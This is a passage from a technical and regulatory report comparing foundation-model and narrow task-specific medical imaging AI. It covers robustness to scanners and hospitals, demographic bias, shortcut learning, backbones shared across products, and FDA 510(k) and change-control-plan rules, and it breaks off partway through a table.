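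The best evidence that finished detectors use these signals comes from Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*. They trained models on the features of eight backbones to predict survival in bowel cancer, and tested them on two slices of tumour from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory stained and scanned one slice, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five machines. The models should have given each patient the same prognosis every time. On average, two images of the same patient received the same classification about 75% of the time with the worst backbone, 82% with the second worst, and 85% to 91% with the other six.

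Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between two slices of a tumour. But scores also varied substantially when different machines scanned the same slice, so a patient's predicted outcome could depend on which scanner the hospital uses.

### Age, sex and race in chest X-ray models

In an influential early study, Glocker and colleagues compared a chest X-ray foundation model with a conventional network. The foundation model's developers had pretrained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. The conventional network, a DenseNet-121, had also started from everyday photographs but was then trained fully on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. The comparison used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients, with 38,240 of the images set aside for testing.

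Glocker and colleagues examined the three main directions along which each model's features varied, which mostly captured disease. The foundation model's features differed significantly in ten of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups, compared with four of 12 for the conventional network. They then trained three disease detectors on the foundation model's features and measured sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. This measure was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups when recognising X-rays with no finding, and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average when detecting fluid around the lungs. The conventional network had smaller gaps and better overall performance.

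The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the foundation model stayed frozen while all the conventional network's weights had been adjusted to images from the hospital that supplied the test images. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the difference. Their result is a reason for caution about one product used in one way, and newer models need to be tested separately.

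Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, mainly studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and written reports from a Boston hospital. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero's miss rates differed more between groups than those of three radiologists. If Black patients made up the same share of this test set as of CheXpert overall, they supplied only about 36 of the images, so the figures for race are uncertain. In a much larger test on 39,053 images from a Spanish collection, the miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The miss rates for patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

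Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional network of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on new images from the Boston hospital, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on images from elsewhere. A company that tests for bias only at the hospital that supplied the pretraining data could therefore misjudge which model is fairer.

In the Boston data, the groups whose illnesses CheXzero missed more often also had fewer false alarms. This pattern can arise even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. Suppose the AUC is 0.92 in both groups A and B, but everyone in group B gets a somewhat higher score. If both groups share one threshold, the results might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

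| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 16% |
| Group B | 93% | 31% |

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray detectors built on nine frozen public backbones. No detector's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either of the two hospitals that recorded race, but false-positive rates differed significantly for 107 detectors at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively.

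No significant AUC differences were found, but modest ones could have gone undetected because the test set included only 515 Black patients from CheXpert, and few of them would have had any particular finding. The gaps in false positives, however, are large enough to matter.

Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they pretrained their own backbones on racially balanced data, and even when they used a backbone with random weights. Pretraining therefore cannot be the only cause of the gap. The patients, images or labels probably contribute much of it, so a company that replaced its foundation model with a small network could still have the same gap.

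*OphMAE* (2026) compares two foundation models for eye scans. Accuracy and AUC were usually close between the sexes and between racial groups, but miss rates and predictive values often differed. An audit should therefore include sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold that clinicians will use.

### Larger and more varied pretraining

Pretraining on more varied data can reduce these problems. BIFOLD says the best models in the PathoROB tests were larger ones trained on more diverse data and those that combined images with text reports. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, cites the same study's correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. Developers with more data often also have data from more hospitals and use newer methods, so the correlation does not show which of these improves robustness.

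Size alone seems to improve robustness only up to a point. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology foundation models with two older general networks. When they split the data so that the test images looked unlike the training images, large and medium-sized foundation models typically lost about 0.07 of AUC, while the older networks and some smaller foundation models lost up to 0.36. When they distorted the images instead, robustness stopped improving beyond roughly 300 to 600 million weights. But the older networks were at a disadvantage because they were frozen and only an output layer was trained, whereas a company building a task-specific model would normally train the whole network.

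A newer release can also be worse than the one it replaces. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on de Jong and colleagues' index, down from 0.84 for the original Phikon.

The variety in pretraining data has to cover the differences that matter at the hospitals where clinicians will use the product. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain MRI model whose accuracy was broadly similar across age, sex and race. Accuracy differed mainly between scanner makers, on two types of scan, and most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. The paper attributes the gaps to the mix of data "rather than systematic model failure", but the cause matters little to a hospital that uses another make of scanner.

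*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes its general X-ray model as among the least biased by sex and age. This claim is based partly on how many comparisons showed no significant difference, and only three of the nine age comparisons did.

### What the remedies achieved

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the easiest remedy. In the invented example, raising group B's threshold would lower its false-positive rate to 16%, matching group A's. But sensitivity in group B would also fall from 93% to 84%, so the software would miss more disease in that group. Separate thresholds cannot help if the model is worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in one group.

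Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking thresholds before retraining a model, though they did not test this remedy themselves. They cite Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views. The software can apply these thresholds without knowing the patient's race, whereas thresholds for each racial group would require reliable records of race and enough positive cases to set each one. Aidoc's rib fracture test had 36 positive scans known to be from women, which would be a weak basis even for separate thresholds by sex.

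Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to CheXzero's text prompt, for example "female patient". The gaps shrank for lung opacity and for X-rays with no finding, but not for pneumonia. Corrections that work at one hospital may also fail at others. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which models adjusted to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

Local training data can make models more robust to differences in staining and scanners. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied staining to the training set. A hospital normally cannot retrain a locked product, so it depends on the maker to collect the slides and retrain it.

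Researchers have also tried to remove the hospital signal. The simplest methods standardise the colours of the slides or adjust the embeddings so that those from different hospitals are more alike. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, combining the two did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, a method that changes the backbone itself. SPECTRA trains a small set of added weights so that images of the same place in a tissue get similar embeddings under different combinations of stain and scanner. The training images cover 46 types of human tissue. All seven backbones in the study improved on PathoROB, with Phikon-v2 rising from 0.470 to 0.836. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model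 to keep. The average AUC also rose for every backbone on 38 cancer classification tasks that were not used for that choice, which is better evidence. For several models, however, stated confidence matched actual accuracy less closely after the training, so a maker that applied SPECTRA would need to recheck its thresholds.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers ten backbones and also reports improvements. But according to the SPECTRA paper, the training data and method behind these improvements were still unpublished as of September 2026, so an auditor could not reproduce the result.

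Henriksen and colleagues trained the small model on top with a penalty for giving different scores to two scans of the same tissue, without changing the backbones. Agreement between images of the same patient rose above 93% for six of the eight backbones. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement for the model built on Virchow2 rose from 80% to 97% and its AUC from 0.63 to 0.73. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. The best setting ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the backbone and the task, so a company would have to tune it for each product.

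This remedy is the most convincing because it made the final predictions more consistent and usually more accurate. It will be harder to use in radiology because, while a laboratory can rescan a glass slide repeatedly, a hospital can't justify giving a patient five CTs on five machines to collect training data.

### One backbone in several products

If several products share a backbone, one flaw can affect them all. For example, Aidoc's rib fracture and aortic dissection programs may both rely on CARE1. If a hospital's CT scanner software update made images slightly smoother and the backbone handled smoother images badly, both programs could become less accurate at once, although they look for unrelated conditions. Anyone who tampered with a backbone's weights before device makers adopted it could also plant a fault in every product built on it.

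A shared backbone also matters when a hospital uses two products as a double check. Suppose two rib fracture detectors each miss 5% of fracture cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the formula is

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each detector and r is the correlation between their misses. For 1,000 patients with fractures, this gives the following results.

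| Correlation (r) | Cases both detectors miss | Chance that the second misses a case the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 53% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 50 | 100% |

When the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than ten times as many fractures get past both as when the misses are independent. Each product's own test would give the same result in all three cases, because it measures only that product's 5% miss rate. A radiologist may therefore mistake two negative results for two separate opinions.

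Products with the same backbone may make different mistakes. Henriksen and colleagues found that consistency varied between training runs on the same backbone. Hibou-L, another of their backbones, gave the least accurate survival predictions but the most accurate lymph node predictions. Combining different backbones can help. In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues found that a combination of two models beat the individual models in 55% of tasks. This suggests that the models' errors differed to some extent, but it does not measure how much they overlapped. There seem to be no published measurements of this overlap for cleared products that share a backbone.

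A hospital or outside researcher could run two products with the same backbone on the same positive scans and count the misses they share. If each product missed five of 104 scans and the misses were independent, the chance of sharing two or more would be less than 2%. A larger overlap than expected by chance would not prove that the backbone was responsible, because some findings, such as hairline fractures, are hard for any software to detect. The tester would also need a third product with a different backbone, to see whether the first two share more misses with each other than with the third. The tester would have to know which backbone each product contains to make this comparison.

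## Whether a narrower model fails in fewer ways

A hospital has good reason to buy a separate small model for each finding, because this avoids the risks of a shared backbone. A company that trains a rib fracture network from random weights can list every scan it used, so an auditor can compare the test set with a complete record. The network gives one answer, so the company's claim about it has only one sensitivity and one specificity to verify. After a change, the company can repeat a single test on about 300 scans. When the network makes a mistake, the company has fewer possible causes to investigate, because no other developer's pretraining is involved.

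A product that does only one task gives a single answer, makes a single claim and is easy to retest. This is equally true of a foundation model fine-tuned to flag rib fractures and nothing else. The small model's complete record is a real advantage. The argument about causes is harder to judge, because a network can have a fully documented history and still not have learned to recognise the disease.

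### Shortcuts in networks with known training data

The best-known evidence comes from conventional networks trained on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained a network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

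Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (about 34%) than in the NIH images (about 1%). As a result, roughly nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with one in five images without it. Networks could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the test images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861.

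They then tested this explanation by changing the mix of training images. When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals that supplied the images, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. Using the shortcut therefore raised the network's score in tests at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

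During the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one public collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image.

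In both cases the researchers knew where every image came from. That knowledge helps if someone uses it to count the positive and negative scans from each hospital, since a large imbalance is a warning sign. A company that fine-tunes a foundation model can count its labelled scans in the same way.

A network can also use signs of treatment as a shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube into the chest, so a network can score well by detecting tubes. It would then miss the untreated patients who most need the alert. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), which compares eight foundation models with a network trained from scratch, records which patients in its pneumothorax data had a chest tube. An auditor can ask the maker of either kind of model for separate results for patients without a tube.

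### Single-finding products in hospitals

Independent studies of commercial products show how narrow software performs on ordinary patients. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.0 of Aidoc's program for detecting bleeding inside the skull on 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva, with its results hidden from the radiologists. The software missed 53 of the 331 bleeds, giving it a sensitivity of 84.0% (interval 79.7% to 87.5%), and had a specificity of 94.4%. Trainee radiologists missed 12 bleeds and had a specificity of 99.6%.

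The comparison probably favours the trainees, because the reference standard was a senior radiologist's final report, which began as the trainee's draft. The software caught six of the 12 bleeds that the trainees missed, so it might have been useful as a second reader despite its lower accuracy.

The software's sensitivity was 95.2% for patients bleeding at several sites and 69.2% for patients bleeding at one. For subdural bleeds (those between the brain and its tough outer covering) with no other type present, it was 58.5%, and the software found only two of the eight chronic ones. Overall sensitivity therefore depends on a hospital's mix of patients. In Geneva, 57% of the patients with a bleed were bleeding at several sites, so overall sensitivity was 0.57 × 95.2% + 0.43 × 69.2% = 84%. If only a quarter of another hospital's cases had bleeding at several sites, it would be about 76%.

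Such differences may help explain why sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3% in the six studies of this product that Pedrini and colleagues compare. Specificity varied much less, from 93.9% to 97.7%. The studies also differed in their methods, and perhaps in software version.

Reviews of other haemorrhage products show a similar spread. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled results for commercial systems and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. Sensitivity was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers 32 studies of 13 products, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7%, and lists four more products with no published studies.

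Products with nearly the same claim can also perform very differently on the same patients. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management* describes a test of three commercial fracture detectors on X-rays from 1,210 emergency patients. Their sensitivities were similar, between 90.2% and 92.6%, but for every 100 sets of X-rays without a fracture, SmartUrgence would raise about 8 false alarms, BoneView about 10 and Rayvolve about 30.

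A single claim can cover easy and hard versions of a condition. Stroke software, for example, looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports a multi-centre evaluation in which sensitivity was above 87.3% for blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but only 69.2% for those in the next segment.

Some narrow models transfer well to new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* presents internal and external results from six studies. A prostate MRI product approved in Europe had a sensitivity of 96% internally and 95% externally, while its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. The AUC of a network that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT fell from 0.91 to 0.90. A model's small size still does not justify skipping external testing.

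### Small and adapted models on the same task

Scores from different studies are a poor guide to which kind of model is better. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* pools 51 studies of models that predict a genetic feature of bowel cancer from tissue slides. The median AUC was 0.910 in the 19 foundation model studies and 0.879 in the 32 task-specific ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.124). The patients and slides also differed between studies.

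Comparing models by label, as "task-specific" or "foundation", can also mislead. In *Bridging the gap in cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging artificial intelligence implementations*, Tavakoli, Rahsepar and Kim (2025) compare a heart MRI foundation model, which detected disease with 70% accuracy, to task-specific models that reportedly reached 86–96%. But the foundation model received only three frames from a single slice of the heart. Their main example of successful specialisation is their own model, ScarNet, which Tavakoli and colleagues made by fine-tuning the foundation model MedSAM to outline heart scars.

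Studies that train both kinds of model on the same images are more informative. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared networks that outline bowel polyps, breast lesions on ultrasound and skin lesions in photographs. The foundation model was the smallest version of DINOv2, which has 22 million weights and was pretrained on 142 million everyday images. They compared it with two versions of the U-Net, a standard design for outlining structures, each with about 8 million weights that started at random values.

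Kutlusan and Li scored the outlines mainly with the Dice score, which measures how far the software's outline overlaps with the expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the software's outline + area of the expert's outline).

Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On polyp images from the training sources, the plain U-Net and DINOv2 both scored 0.88. On images from other sources, DINOv2 beat both U-Nets on all eight test sets, by 0.008 to 0.107. One of those sets consisted entirely of images from another of the eight, so there were effectively seven. Two of the 16 margins were too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

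The number of labelled training images mattered more on images from new sources. With 326 polyp images for training, the second version, a residual U-Net, scored 0.05 below DINOv2 on familiar sources and 0.135 below it on new ones. With 1,305 images, it matched DINOv2 on familiar sources, but the gap on new sources had only halved.

The comparison was fair to the small networks. Kutlusan and Li trained them with a well-regarded method, searched for suitable learning rates and used stronger image distortions than for DINOv2. On two polyp test sets, their plain U-Net scored about 0.23 higher than published results for the original U-Net. They also tried five changes to the residual U-Net's set-up with 326 images, but even the best version scored 0.103 lower than DINOv2 on new sources.

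The models failed in different ways. On polyp images from new sources, DINOv2 scored below 0.1 on 48 images, compared with 54 for the plain U-Net and 69 for the residual U-Net. But DINOv2 drew no outline on 12 of these images, while the plain U-Net always drew one. The missed polyps were mostly small. Kutlusan and Li suspect that DINOv2 misses them because it divides an image into a coarse grid of 256 squares, though they did not test this directly. A clinician would probably prefer a rough outline of a small polyp to none, so the model with the better average score is not necessarily safer.

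In *nnFoundation*, the broadest comparison for CT, MRI and PET, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two foundation models on 2.1 million scans and tested them on 108 tasks. The main baseline was nnU-Net, which configures and trains a new network from scratch for each dataset. Across 34 sets of scans, none of the earlier foundation models outlined structures better than nnU-Net, but the new convolutional model outperformed it by 0.019 on the Dice scale.

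Harsy and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, in seven pairings. Their convolutional foundation model scored 0.749 on the unfamiliar data, and the network trained from scratch scored 0.704. Most of this gap was already present on familiar data. The foundation model kept 88.8% of its original score and the other network kept 87.4%, so both lost about 0.10. Pretraining made the model more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but it didn't make the model much less sensitive to a change of hospital.

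Pretraining can even reduce performance. In whole-scan classification, the pretrained convolutional model did worse than the same design trained from scratch, although a transformer improved considerably with pretraining. Harsy and colleagues had good reason to want their own model to perform better, but their team includes a developer of nnU-Net, so they are unlikely to have configured the competing model badly.

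Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, show that fine-tuning settings can change which model scores higher. They compared EVA-X-S, a model pretrained on about 520,000 chest X-rays, with five networks pretrained on ImageNet. EVA-X-S had an AUC of 0.828 when fine-tuned with settings close to those its developers recommend, against 0.814 for the average of the five networks. Its AUC fell to 0.798, below that average, when it was fine-tuned with the settings chosen for the other networks. DenseNet-121, the best of the five, scored between 0.805 and 0.809 whichever settings they used.

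The foundation model in this comparison, EVA-X-S, has 22 million weights, about a tenth as many as the five networks combined. Its pretraining images included part of the collection used for the test, although its developers say they excluded the test images. All the test images came from one source, so the study doesn't show how the models perform at other hospitals.

Seelaboyina and Khan also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20 should have it. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 0.376 to 0.441 for models trained with extra weight on rare findings, and 0.024 or less for models trained the ordinary way. The foundation model behaved like the others under both methods, so training method mattered far more than pretraining.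 Makers can correct calibration afterwards, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) cautions that correction methods developed on everyday photographs may not work as well on medical images.

The largest losses came when the patients changed. In *From Adults to Children* (2026), Inácio, Proença and Neves trained two ImageNet networks and six foundation models on adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. Every model lost more than ten percentage points of AUC. The best and worst results both came from foundation models. RAD-DINO still scored about 79% on children, while BioViL-T, with its backbone frozen, fell from 81% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. The adult and child images came from different collections, so they differed in more than the patients' ages.

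The table shows scores for the plain U-Net on polyps and breast lesions, and for DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays. The "elsewhere" scores for polyps and breast lesions are averages over two independent test sets.

| Study | Task and score | Labelled training images | Task-specific: home / elsewhere | Adapted: home / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlusan and Li | Polyps, Dice | 1,305 | 0.880 / 0.685 | 0.878 / 0.734 |
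| Kutlusan and Li | Breast lesions, Dice | 479 | 0.818 / 0.643 | 0.803 / 0.709 |
| Harsy and colleagues | Structures on 3D scans, Dice | Varied | about 0.81 / 0.704 | 0.844 / 0.749 |
| Seelaboyina and Khan | Chest X-ray findings, AUC | 77,988 | 0.808 / not tested | 0.828 / not tested |
| Inácio and colleagues | Chest X-rays, adults then children, AUC | 11,894 | 0.884 / 0.664 | 0.932 / 0.788 |

The last row makes the adapted models look better as a group than they are, because it shows RAD-DINO, the best of the six. Two of the others scored about 0.68 on children when all their weights were updated, close to DenseNet-121.

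Small models did best on fine detail and on well-labelled data from their training sources. When Kutlusan and Li allowed an error of only two pixels at the edge of a lesion, both U-Nets beat DINOv2 on all three test sets from the training sources. That could matter for a product that measures tumours. Adapted models did better with few labels and, in most comparisons, on data from other sources, which seriously weakens the view that narrow models are safer.

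These are research models, and the wider literature includes few of the tests that matter here. Of the 705 adaptation studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 24.5% had confirmed external validation and 1.4% reported calibration or uncertainty. None met their standard for strong evidence. The review compares ways of adapting foundation models, so it can't show whether small models would do better. It does show that good results on local data are a weak basis for choosing a method. In one brain tumour study it describes, a fully fine-tuned model and a frozen one did about equally well on local slides, but the frozen one did better on slides from elsewhere.

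### Whether small networks are easier to inspect

DenseNet-121 has about 7 million weights, fewer than most foundation models, but nobody can read a rule for recognising pneumonia from them. In practice, people who want to know why a network gave an answer use heat maps, which work much the same way for networks of any size.

A heat map can expose an obvious fault, such as attention to a text marker. It is less useful when it highlights the right region, because a highlighted lung does not show whether the network responded to an infection or to the grain of one scanner's images. Some maps barely depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced similar-looking maps, including for small networks.

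Examining errors one by one is often more productive. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues sorted the software's 101 false alarms by cause. Thickened membranes accounted for 35, dense masses for 16 and image artefacts for another 16. Most of the rest were calcium deposits or normal blood vessels. A radiologist who knows these causes can dismiss many false alarms quickly. Sorting them required an experienced reader and images on which the software had marked the suspected bleed. US rules do not allow triage software to mark a location, so an American hospital may have only the alert.

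One advantage of a small network is that its maker can afford to retrain it to find the cause of its errors. Zech and colleagues found the cause of their network's failure by changing the training data and retraining. If a company suspects that its fracture network learned a shortcut from one hospital's scans, it can remove those scans, retrain the network and see whether the errors stop. The maker of an adapted model can do this with its fine-tuning data, but rarely with the pretraining data. Harsy and colleagues used more than 50,000 GPU-hours on evaluation alone, and could not afford the repeated pretraining needed to find out whether their gains came from the amount of data, its variety or the way they selected it.

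### Eleven small models or one shared model

A fair comparison also has to account for the number of products needed to cover the same findings. Aidoc's K252970 covers eleven findings with software built on a foundation model. To match that coverage with small models, a hospital would need eleven of them, possibly from several companies.

| | Eleven small models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
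| Training histories to check | 11 short ones | 1 long one, including pretraining |
| Thresholds to set | 11 | 11 |
| Accuracy claims to verify | 11 | 11 |
| Update schedules to follow | Up to 11 | 1 |
| Findings to retest after one update | 1 | Up to 11 |
| Findings that one fault can affect | Usually 1 | Up to 11 |

If every model changes once a year, both arrangements require eleven retests a year. A shared model needs all eleven at once, while retests of small models are spread over the year and someone has to track up to eleven release dates. A single maker can also reuse scans across findings, as Aidoc did for K252970.

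Faults follow a similar pattern. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year, and that a fault in the shared model affects all eleven findings. With eleven independent small models, the chance that at least one develops a fault is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. With the shared model it is 5%. The average number of affected findings is 0.55 a year in both cases. The hospital is therefore choosing between more frequent faults that usually affect one finding and rarer faults that affect all eleven. A fault in the shared model is more disruptive but also easier to notice, since several kinds of alert would change together.

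The 5% is invented, but declines in performance are common enough to make upkeep a real cost. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that detected a decline in eight of the 18 medical image classifiers its developers tested it on. To detect such declines, a department with eleven products needs labelled local scans for each finding. It would need the same scans for a shared model with eleven claims, but it would have only one supplier to call when something looks wrong.

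The small models remain easier to trace only if every maker keeps good records and is willing to share them. The small models are clearly less work for a hospital that wants only one or two findings.

### What each kind of narrowness buys

A narrow model has a training record short enough for its maker to check in full, and it takes little compute to retrain when someone suspects a particular cause of error. A fault also usually affects only one finding. However, a narrow model can still learn shortcuts and may not work at another hospital. In most of the recent comparisons, the adapted model did better at other hospitals.

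A narrow claim limits which patients the software can affect. All eight models that Inácio and colleagues tested became much less accurate on children, so choosing a different one would not have solved the problem. Restricting the label to adults would have solved it, provided that the software also rejected children's scans. Similarly, if a haemorrhage detector usually misses chronic subdural bleeds, its maker could exclude them from the claim. The software would be no better at finding them, but clinicians would know that the absence of an alert does not rule them out.

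Each exclusion that narrows a claim leaves some patients without the software's help, and exclusions work only if staff know about them or the software enforces them. Any maker can narrow its claim, including one that builds on a foundation model. Such a company can accept the longer check of its training data in return for better accuracy at new hospitals, and still seek permission to flag only one finding in the kinds of patients on whom it has tested the product.

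## Changing a model after clearance

FDA clearance applies to one version of the software, whatever claim the company chooses. Companies then want to change that version, for example to correct an error, support a new scanner or adopt a better backbone.

### When a change needs a new 510(k)

By regulation, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its device, or for a major change in intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets this test, and the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) provides a flowchart for the decision. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, or only to return the software to its cleared specification, probably doesn't need a new 510(k). A change probably needs one if it creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, requires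 a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

The rule also covers improvements. A company that retrains its rib fracture network to catch many more fractures should expect to file a submission even if every test goes well, because the rule concerns what the change could do. The company can use successful tests to confirm a decision not to file, but not to overturn a risk assessment that calls for a submission.

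The maker has to compare each new version with the one the FDA most recently cleared, not with the previous update. If four updates in a row each lower sensitivity by one percentage point, each change looks minor, but the fourth version is four points worse than the software the FDA reviewed. If the maker decides that it doesn't need to file for a new clearance, it documents the change and keeps the record for FDA inspectors, and a hospital that looks up the existing clearance will not find that record there.

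A maker that modifies its own device can often use a Special 510(k) if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. Aidoc used this route for a version of its rib fracture device that it says it rebuilt on a foundation model, and the FDA cleared it in 26 days. The training had changed considerably, but the task and performance goals were the same, and the test scans almost certainly were too. Eligibility for this route seems to depend on whether the test is familiar, regardless of how much of the network is new.

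### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get permission for future changes in advance. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without filing again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA explained what it wants a plan to include in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition, which has the same title, keeps the plan's three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that this edition also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

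The first part lists the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more makes of scanner, and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will apply each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

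The second part is the test protocol, which covers how the maker will collect and label new scans, retrain the model, test the result, release the update, and inform users. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and compares the new version with both the original and the latest release. If the maker plans to reuse test scans, the FDA asks how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them. The maker does not release a version that fails unless it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan and tests again.

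In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. Suppose a company plans to retrain its rib fracture software and to support a new scanner. Retraining might improve results on the old scanners but worsen them on the new one, and the company could miss this if it assessed each change only separately.

Two of the agency's hypothetical examples show that a plan covers only the changes it lists, made according to its protocol. In the first, a company has triage software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its plan lets it raise the software's sensitivity and support more X-ray machines without a new submission. The company then uses the same image database to train the software to flag pneumothorax. This requires a new submission because the plan did not list pneumothorax, even though the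 new function is as accurate as the old one. In the second, a company makes a listed change but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission.

A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan, which guards against gradual decline. A later version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. The maker normally has to file again to amend the plan itself, though a Special 510(k) may be enough.

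The FDA gives the title and version number of each authorised change plan in the device's authorisation letter. The fields Lee and Youn took from the agency's list of AI devices do not include change plans, so counting the plans requires reading the letters. Reading them would also show whether any plan covers a product built on a foundation model. In its comment on the Harrison.ai petition, RSNA (2026) called plans and related pilot programmes "voluntary and inconsistently implemented".

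### A regulation for measurement software

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the agency has written the plan into a regulation for one type of imaging software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), took effect on 17 June 2026. The classification dates from February 2023, when the FDA granted a De Novo request from Caption Health for software that measures ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Other companies can now use the 510(k) route for similar software that takes measurements from images and comes with a change plan.

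The order requires these makers to document the planned changes and how they will test them, and to assess the risks. The test data must be independent of the data used in training or development, with enough cases from important groups of patients and types of equipment to give a confidence interval for each. The label must state that the device has a plan, describe the changes made so far, summarise current performance and include a version history. A hospital could therefore see which version it is running and what the maker changed. Aidoc's customers would otherwise have to piece this together from clearance summaries.

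Like the January 2025 draft guidance, the order does not make clear whether its rule on independent test data covers the data used to train a purchased backbone. The order does not cover rib fracture triage software, because that software produces alerts rather than measurements. A triage company can still submit a plan, but these specific rules would not apply to it.

### Three changes, worked through

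Suppose one company sells a small rib fracture network, and another sells several products built on one backbone. Both make the same three changes.

| Change | Small network | Products on a shared backbone | Data for the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Rib fractures | The finding whose threshold moved | Stored scores from the existing test scans |
| New fine-tuning data | Rib fractures | Every finding whose weights changed | Old test scans for comparison, plus new ones |
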